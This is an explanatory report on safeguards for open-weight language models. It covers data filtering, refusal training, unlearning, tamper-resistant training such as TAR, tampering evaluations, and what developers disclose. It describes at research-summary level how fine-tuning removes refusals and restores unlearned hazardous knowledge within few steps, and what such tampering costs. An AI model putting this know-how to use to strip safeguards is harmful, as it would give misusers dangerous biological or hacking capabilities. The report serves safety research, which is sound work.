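Editing a model's beliefs (problem 5) means teaching it false information about a hazardous procedure, so that any instructions it gives would not work. Problem 6 arises because a model without knowledge of a subject can still answer questions on it if the user supplies a textbook or connects the model to a search engine. In a split model (problems 11 and 12), some layers run on the user's device and the rest stay on the developer's server, which slows the model down because the two parts have to keep exchanging data.

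None of the 16 solutions would let a developer switch off a copy on someone else's machine, but the groups would make up for the loss of control in different ways. Work on training data and tamper-resistant training aims to produce safeguards that work without enforcement. Tampering evaluations help a developer decide whether to publish at all. Staged-release methods postpone the loss of control, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a split, locked or encrypted model is not open-weight in the traditional sense. Provenance tools could help people find altered models and trace their origins.

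Companies also have limited reasons to work on these problems. Enough tampering will defeat any safeguard they develop, so Casper and colleagues describe the research as a risky investment with limited reward. Outsiders could do more of it, but some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

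### What developers report

To find out which safeguards developers were using, Casper and colleagues chose the most-downloaded model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025, as of 15 October. They then checked the technical reports and model cards (the documentation pages that accompany models) for any mention of the five groups of safeguards.

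Six of the ten developers reported choosing or filtering training data for safety. IBM devoted a whole section of its Granite-3.3 documentation to this, while OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote roughly a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences. Filtering may matter most for tamper resistance when it is applied to pretraining data, but some of these passages concern data for later safety training. Only OpenAI reported tampering evaluations, in a separate paper on gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance.

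Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". Developers may be using these safeguards without documenting them, or the methods may not yet work well enough to use. The survey also records how much a developer wrote about a safeguard, which shows little about whether it works. It leaves out the filters that several of the companies have published to run alongside their models.

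The results of a larger survey look more favourable at first. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 75.2% of them and an acceptable-use policy for 21.2%. The second figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because neither their model cards nor their licences refer to the company's usage policy. Counting that policy would have raised the figure to about 40%.

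The 75.2% figure is compatible with the near-absence of tampering evaluations in the smaller survey, because safety sections often contain only general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without describing how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. Chae and colleagues also found that the depth of a model's safety documentation was almost unrelated to its popularity and varied more with who developed it.

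Both surveys predate a change in practice at Z.ai, one of the ten developers whose documentation Casper and colleagues examined. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account relies on Z.ai's own release statement, published on 14 August 2026, three weeks before the weights, and three of the framework's contributors work for the company.

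In December, DeepSeek, another of the ten, promised tests without server guardrails. These would not amount to a tampering evaluation unless the testers also tried to undo the refusal training in the weights.

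## Suppressed and missing capabilities

When a model gives no help with a dangerous request, the capability may be suppressed, meaning the model learned the relevant facts and then learned to decline, or missing, meaning it never learned them. On a hosted service, the user gets no help either way. The difference matters once people have the weights, because they only have to uncover a suppressed capability but must teach the model a missing one, which requires suitable training material.

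A low test score does not show whether a capability is suppressed or missing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on long-form questions about biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline on the same test. They attribute the gain partly to the end of the refusals and partly to greater skill in biology, so some of the ability was already in the released weights and some was new.

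### Why refusal training only suppresses

Refusal training shows a pretrained model harmful requests paired with refusals, and each step makes a refusal a little more likely. But a refusal to name a compound contains no chemistry, so it does not correct or overwrite what the model has learned about chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay as they were. A little more fine-tuning on a related task is then enough to revive them.

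This also explains why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current training examples. When a law firm fine-tunes a model on its contracts, that error measures only how well the model predicts contracts, not whether it still refuses to help with nerve agents. The weights responsible for refusing can therefore change without increasing the error the firm is watching.

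O'Brien and colleagues took a model that had learned hazardous biology in pretraining and applied a safeguard that goes further than refusal training, because it scrambles the way the model processes hazardous text. Then they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The safeguard quickly stopped working, and the model could answer the hazardous questions again. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the scores of models that had never been trained on the hazardous material. The articles had therefore not taught the first model the answers, and the knowledge must have survived in its weights.

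That experiment offers a practical way to tell suppressed capabilities from missing ones. If training on unrelated text restores a capability, it was only suppressed. The experiment also shows how little an attacker may need, since Wikipedia is free and training on it requires no knowledge of biology.

Deliberate removal is more thorough. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its scores on general tests. Because they used OpenAI's own training systems, their result doesn't show how much effort an outsider would need, but wider research suggests it would be little. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Even defences designed to resist tampering have lasted only several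 hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering takes effect before the model learns anything, so if it works, a holder has no hidden knowledge to uncover. The UK AI Security Institute based its favourable estimate of how well filtering resists harmful fine-tuning on *Deep Ignorance*. In that study, O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of models from scratch with the same design, each on 550 billion tokens of text but with different material left out. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

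Their target was what they call biothreat proxy knowledge: facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They started from papers that experts had already sorted into hazardous and ordinary biology. A language model read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and picked out technical terms unlikely to appear in everyday text, which gave a list of 6,178 terms. The filtering then had two stages:

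1. A simple program searched every training document for the terms. Any document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data, which disposed of about 92% of the documents at almost no cost.
2. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous knowledge. The team discarded those that scored above a set threshold.

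The second stage exists because the word list is imprecise. On labelled test documents, the list caught about 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on the test set. Most of the rest was material a developer would want to keep.

The team tested two filters. The strict one discarded every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised and instructive text. The milder one used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

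Filtering took little compute compared with training. Training one of these models took about 8.32 · P · D operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With P = 6.86 billion and D = 550 billion, that comes to 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. The classifier's work grows with D but does not depend on P, so the share should fall for larger models. This figure does not include any retraining needed if the filter fails. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from the beginning.

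The table gives the main results as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on either hazardous test.

| Filtering | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
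| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

O'Brien and colleagues used two tests of hazardous knowledge because a model can do well on multiple choice without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark they started from, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models scored at or barely above chance on this harder test. Their remaining lead over chance on multiple choice may partly reflect skill at taking tests.

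Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The strict filter lowered the average score by about half a point, and the two milder ones raised it slightly.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics. This took about 10,000 steps and roughly 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models were still resistant when the run ended, and the test went no further. Another form of tampering, which interferes with a model's internal calculations as it runs, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder test.

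That much resistance may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of tampering is not many in absolute terms. The text they used for tampering amounts to less than a thousandth of the models' training text, and anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Casper and colleagues think thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars.

The greater obstacle may be collecting the training text. The benchmark and its collections of papers, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to create, according to the researchers. Text that would help someone build a real weapon could be harder to assemble, because recognising it takes expertise. But nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model learns from it. This is the main uncertainty about how much protection data filtering gives, and more computing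 alone will not resolve it.

Besides omitting hazardous papers from the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried having another model rewrite them with false information and mixing the results into the final phase of training. They expected that a model trained on false facts would be harder to teach the correct ones. The models did learn slightly more slowly during later tampering, but the false documents often raised their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess.

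The study is limited by the models it tested. Even the unfiltered model was no expert, because the team stopped training once it reached 50% on the original benchmark, and none of the models could hold a conversation or use tools. As with any tampering test, someone else may also find a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues made this easier to check by publishing the models and their code, though they withheld the text they had filtered out. Independent checks would be useful because Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, who led the study, are also the first two names on the survey that cites it as a success.

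### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got less encouraging results. It screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material with the filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They removed the refusals from both models and gave them the same biology tests.

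They expected gpt-oss to do worse, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. OpenAI says filtering "did not lead to easy wins", while Casper and colleagues call it ineffective.

Both descriptions are fair, but the result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams removed very different amounts. A word list that catches 98% of hazardous documents leaves a model little hazardous material to learn from. When a developer halves a dataset, a fact that appeared in a hundred papers may still appear in fifty. OpenAI's comparison is also less controlled, because its two products may differ in other ways that affect biology scores, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the training data.

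Wallace and colleagues suggest a more reassuring interpretation. If o4-mini gained nothing from having twice as much biology text, an adversary might gain little by giving gpt-oss more of it. That could well be true, but the most likely reason is that gpt-oss had already learned most of what it could from such text, which would mean that cutting the text had failed as a safeguard.

Other developers publish too little about their experience to settle the question. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what or how much it removed, or how it measured the effect.

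The effectiveness of data filtering also depends on what is removed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. Results have been less durable when developers removed a narrow topic, or removed toxic text to make a model more polite. In some tests, models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a fact about a virus is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model not trained on them cannot state it, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no particular fact. Developers therefore cannot rely on filtering to replace refusal training, even where filtering works well.

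### A filtered model with a textbook

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when a user supplies the facts that a filtered model lacks. Their test had 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A defence added after pretraining stopped models from using the abstract, but it failed once the team combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

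How serious this is depends on what the user needs help with. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if the answer is easy to find, since the user could search for it directly. That is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, but a weapons project would involve finding the right papers among thousands, noticing which ones are wrong and working out what to do when an experiment fails. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, and think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be worse at the job than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

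The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A provider could train a model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. It could then grant or withdraw access without retraining. But anyone who downloads a model can decide which documents to connect to it.

### Facts inferred from harmless data

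Models can also infer information that no single document states. If one paper gives the first half of a procedure and another the second, a filter that judges each document separately may pass both. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models drew general conclusions from scattered pieces of information in their training data. They consider it an open question whether a model can assemble a dangerous capability this way from data that has passed a realistic filter.

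*Deep Ignorance* gives some evidence that models do not easily work out filtered knowledge from related material. Its models were trained on a great deal of ordinary biology and still scored near chance on the harder test of hazardous facts. But they were small, and the test covered individual facts rather than a plan that combined them. Larger models generally learn more from the same text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, so a filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion weights could let through too much for one with a trillion.

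### Knowledge that attackers and defenders share

Biology is a relatively favourable case for filtering training data, because a developer can remove most material on enhancing viruses and still have a model that is good at nearly everything else. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work. The same detailed description of a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it. Much of the skill in writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, is also general programming skill, and removing programming from the training data would eliminate much of the model's commercial value.

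Two Chinese companies nevertheless tried to filter hacking-related material out of training in late 2026. The first was Moonshot, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's account that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased the amount of training after pretraining, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security-related material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

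It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

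| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3. The model gained 48 percentage points with the filtering and would have gained 57 without it. The released model can still write a working exploit for four out of five of these flaws.

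One reason may be that the filtering came late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot could leave security material out of the new training, but that did not remove what K3 had already learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* instead started from random weights. Another possible reason is that training on general programming improves hacking ability no matter what other material a developer removes. The published scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If the late start was the problem, Moonshot could do better with its next model by filtering from the beginning of pretraining, but this would achieve little if general programming skill was the cause.

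Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that had been publicly available for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. Its aim concerns what the release adds to existing tools, so a model could meet it and still be very good at hacking, as long as other models are better.

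Outsiders can check only part of this. Constantin and the Reuters story both noted at launch that nobody had independently verified the figures. Moonshot published them in a launch post, which Maier distinguishes from a technical report because it says little about the training data or computing used. Moonshot then released the weights as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists them under the company's own licence. Anyone with enough hardware can now measure how well the released model hacks. To confirm what the filtering achieved, they would also need the version without it and Moonshot's in-house test.

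British and American government testers have jointly tested the predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Repeating the test on K3.1 Pro would show how far the additional training has narrowed the gap, though it could not isolate the effect of the filtering.

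Tencent made a broader cut. It says it trained Hy4, released on 4 November 2026, with cybersecurity data limited to "defensive" content. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) among the material the company filtered out. Defenders routinely do the last two, so if the filtering worked, it has probably made Hy4 less useful to them as well.

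Tencent described the measure as part of a "more responsible approach" to training and releasing open models. Reuters reports no score for Hy4 on any hacking test, with or without the filtering, and no independent check. It says Tencent filtered the material "during training", but not whether the filtering began with pretraining. If it did, Hy4 would be a better test than K3.1 Pro of whether filtering can work for hacking, but only if someone publishes a comparison with an unfiltered version.

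## Tamper resistance and its measurement

Enough further training can undo any safeguard in a model's weights, so tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computing needed to undo the safeguard. To measure it, evaluators choose a score and look for the smallest tampering budget that lets the model reach it. This reverses the hospital rule discussed earlier, which set a tampering budget and concerned the highest score a model could reach within it.

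Makers of household safes already specify the attacks their products can withstand. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover attacks with other tools or more time.

Tamper resistance is also worth increasing only up to a point. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no attacker will spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost, because for that much money they could train their own model without safeguards.

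### Units

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, which are easy to record. They also measure it in examples or tokens, computing time and money. The same attack can look large in one unit and small in another, because one step may use a handful of examples or several hundred. At 50 examples per step, a defence that withstands 10,000 examples has withstood only 200 steps.

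Casper and colleagues contrast the best result in independent tests, resistance to the several hundred steps mentioned earlier, with developers' frequent claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Some of that gap may exist only because the first figure counts steps and the second counts examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of Casper and colleagues' survey and gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look far larger.

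None of these units measures the attacker's skill. A step count covers only the successful run, not the failed runs before it or the knowledge needed to set it up. The same safeguard can take a novice weeks to remove and an expert an afternoon.

### How unlearning works

For unlearning, a developer collects one set of text covering knowledge the model should lose and another covering knowledge it should keep. Some methods reverse ordinary training on the first set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. Others push the model's internal activations towards random values when it reads hazardous text. Most methods also train on the second set to limit damage to the model's other knowledge.

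In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight of these methods to the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 and then tried to bring the knowledge back. The table shows results for the original model and five of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25% on the biology test.

| Method | Hazardous biology before tampering (%) | After the most effective tampering (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
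|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |

Before tampering, all five methods appear to have removed the knowledge. Within 16 steps of fine-tuning, every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

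Only TAR held up, and the model it produced struggled to write fluent sentences. Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable.

### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats a loop:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
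2. Measure how much of the hazardous knowledge the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve:

min over θ of λ₁ · E[L_safe(a(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here a is an attack drawn at random from a set the developer has chosen, and a(θ) is the model after that attack. L_safe is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and E averages L_safe over the attacks. L_keep is low if the unattacked model still does well on ordinary text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

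The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When the team tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to make it rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. The team then rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions across many possible next tokens, which held the simulated attacks back for their whole length.

In the team's own tests on hazardous biology, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model's average score rose only to 35.2%. Under the same attacks, models with other safeguards rose back to between 61% and 66%.

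The formula averages only over attacks that the developer thought to simulate, which leaves the method exposed to others. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those in training.

### How the claims fared

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. They write that TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and that RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

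The first retest used the developers' own code and published models, and repeated the same attacks five times with the random elements switched on. The published results fell within the range of these runs, so nobody had misreported anything. But for each of the three TAR attacks repeated, the most successful attack of the five runs raised the score on hazardous biology above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise also failed in its worst runs. Small changes to the set-up made the attacks on both defences succeed more consistently.

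Both defences also left the harmful knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on text whose content its developers had meant it to retain.

The most systematic test so far is TamperBench, which covers 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. Hossain and colleagues scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the answers complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. They also applied seven published defences to three models, and none of the defences reliably withstood full-strength attacks. Most of this work used models with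 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The study covers only refusals, so its results do not carry over to data filtering.

These retests are not entirely separate evidence, because Stephen Casper worked on TamperBench, the unlearning comparison and the survey. But Qi's team at Princeton and Google reached much the same conclusion without him. And Dan Hendrycks, one of the two senior researchers behind TAR, co-wrote the survey, which puts the best independent result at several hundred steps.

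### Why results depend on the tester

An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so one success is enough. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. A developer who tests the same attack only once will usually see it fail and report that the defence held.

Averages can also mislead. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's main results average over 28 attackers, and in the biology tests 20 of these were variations of the same approach on the same data. A defence can do well on such an average and still fail completely against one attack, and a real attacker would use that one. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, though even that is a small sample of what is possible.

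Measured tamper resistance also depends on how testers score the model. An early TAR model scored at chance on the standard biology test because it had lost the ability to answer in that format. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues changed how they asked the questions and read the answers. Testers also have to decide how much an attack may damage the model. Without a limit, some attacks in TamperBench produced models that agreed to every request but had lost most of their general ability, which made them look more dangerous than they were.

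Most tests compare a model before and after tampering. *TamperTest*, a benchmark from 2026, instead tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score. This can distinguish a defence that fails at once from one that weakens gradually, even if both end at the same level.

A more basic objection applies to step counts themselves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that lacks some information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every question and still respond very differently to fine-tuning. The researchers applied this to the *Deep Ignorance* models discussed above. By switching to weights that give the same answers, they made the filtered model learn about as fast on the training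 questions as the unfiltered one, and they could also make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, against about 10,000 in the original study, and the paper limits its finding to those runs. The filtered models also started without the facts, so an attacker would still have to supply them. But the result does undermine the use of step counts to measure tamper resistance, since a developer could make a model look resistant without removing anything, and an attacker might easily reverse the effect.

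### Two newer defences

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* presents PATCHER, a method meant to fix one weakness of TAR. Earlier methods must simulate a new attack for every adjustment to the model, so they keep the attacks short, and training against short attacks prepares a model poorly for long ones. PATCHER runs a longer attack, records the resulting shift in the weights, and reuses it for many adjustments.

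*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence, PATCHER, cut the success rate of harmful requests after tampering by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, compared with the next-best method. All three figures come from models fine-tuned on the same set of harmful examples. With another set, harmful requests succeeded 71.4% of the time on the first benchmark under PATCHER, against 76.1% under ordinary safety training. This is further evidence that a defence's effectiveness can depend heavily on the data an attacker uses.

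Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance training might work better during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

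An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the largest model tested, with about 1 billion weights, up to an unfiltered model's skill at predicting such text. With filtering alone, the attacker needed 0.10 million. Suppression therefore raised the number of tokens required about 20-fold, with almost no loss of skill at predicting general text. This advantage grew with model size.

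The attack still needs very little training data. Two million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the amount used in pretraining, and training on them would take fewer than 70 steps at the number of tokens per step used in *Deep Ignorance*. On medical questions, the suppressed model's lead over one with finer-grained filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Other teams have not yet published attacks on either defence.

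### The loss of general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless. Strong defences have tended to make models somewhat less useful. In its developers' own tests, TAR lowered scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points on subjects the model was supposed to retain. Qi and colleagues found that a later version was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

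On TamperBench, a published TAR model scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the same model without the defence. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. Two other defences cut Llama models' general ability scores to below 0.10 and still left the models easy to tamper with.

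One likely reason is that a model uses some of the same features to understand related subjects. Features that help it understand a dangerous virus also help it understand a vaccine, so training that disrupts its knowledge of the virus can also disrupt its knowledge of the vaccine. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this overlap explains why suppression early in pretraining did more collateral damage in their smaller models. The damage also puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage, since users can choose a rival's open-weight model without such a defence.

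### How much resistance would matter

Even the strongest tamper-resistance results come from tests against inexpensive attacks. *Deep Ignorance* tested 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Larger models would cost more to tamper with. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so tampering with it would cost roughly $80,000 if the cost per step rose in proportion and the number of steps stayed the same. That would stop a hobbyist but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. The estimate is very rough because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes steps cheaper, and nobody knows how the number of steps changes at that size. In Glarou and Jaggi's much smaller models, the number of tokens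 needed to defeat suppression rose fivefold with size, while the number needed to defeat filtering fell slightly.

Removing refusals doesn't require special training text or the expertise to select it. Teaching a model something it never knew does, and with computing this cheap, those are probably the hardest things to obtain.

Some researchers value even modest resistance. Most people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience, and an extra obstacle will make some of them give up or take longer. Resistance can also protect safeguards from accidental damage. TamperBench found that one defence, once tuned, cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under much milder tampering than in its main tests. Qi and colleagues regard protection against harmless fine-tuning as real progress, as long as developers do not present it as protection against attackers.

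The opposing argument is that only the first person to remove a safeguard has to do the full work if they share the altered copy, because everyone else can then use it. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that about 7,000 publicly shared models had been deliberately modified to remove their safeguards.

That number largely determines how much tamper resistance is worth for refusal training, since added resistance would mostly just delay the first altered copy. If the delay is only the 17 hours of computing that the longest *Deep Ignorance* run took, defenders gain almost nothing.

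The case for deterrence is stronger where the attacker must teach the model something dangerous. A group that trained a model on rare material about biological weapons would have reasons to keep the model secret, since publishing it could attract the police and help rivals. Others would then have to repeat the work. The case is weaker for hacking, because criminals already sell one another their tools, and someone who paid to train a better hacking model could recover the cost by selling copies.

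## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are gone

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what someone could make of them by tampering. The worst-case capability of a model is the most dangerous skill that anyone could get out of it within a given budget. In the notation of the hospital rule, where w is the published weights, m a modification and s a test score, it is:

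C(B) = max s(m(w)), over every modification m that costs no more than B

Developers have usually reported s(w), the model's score as shipped, with no tampering. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores between 98.0% and 99.8% for nine models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how well models withstand harmful requests. Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 and Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3 Ultra both score 98.7%. That score is informative about Fable, but it shows almost nothing about what an attacker could do with Nemotron after training away its refusals.

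Scores from testing a model as released matter for people who download it and use it unaltered. To estimate the danger from people who alter it, testers have to alter the model themselves and then test it. This is called a tampering evaluation.

### gpt-oss: training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI carried out the most detailed published evaluation of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training systems, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To test what such an attacker could do, they trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model simply to comply with requests, and two more to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in hacking.

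They wanted to know whether either would approach "High" capability, a level defined in OpenAI's risk policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the biology version with human experts, using baselines from OpenAI.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
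| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

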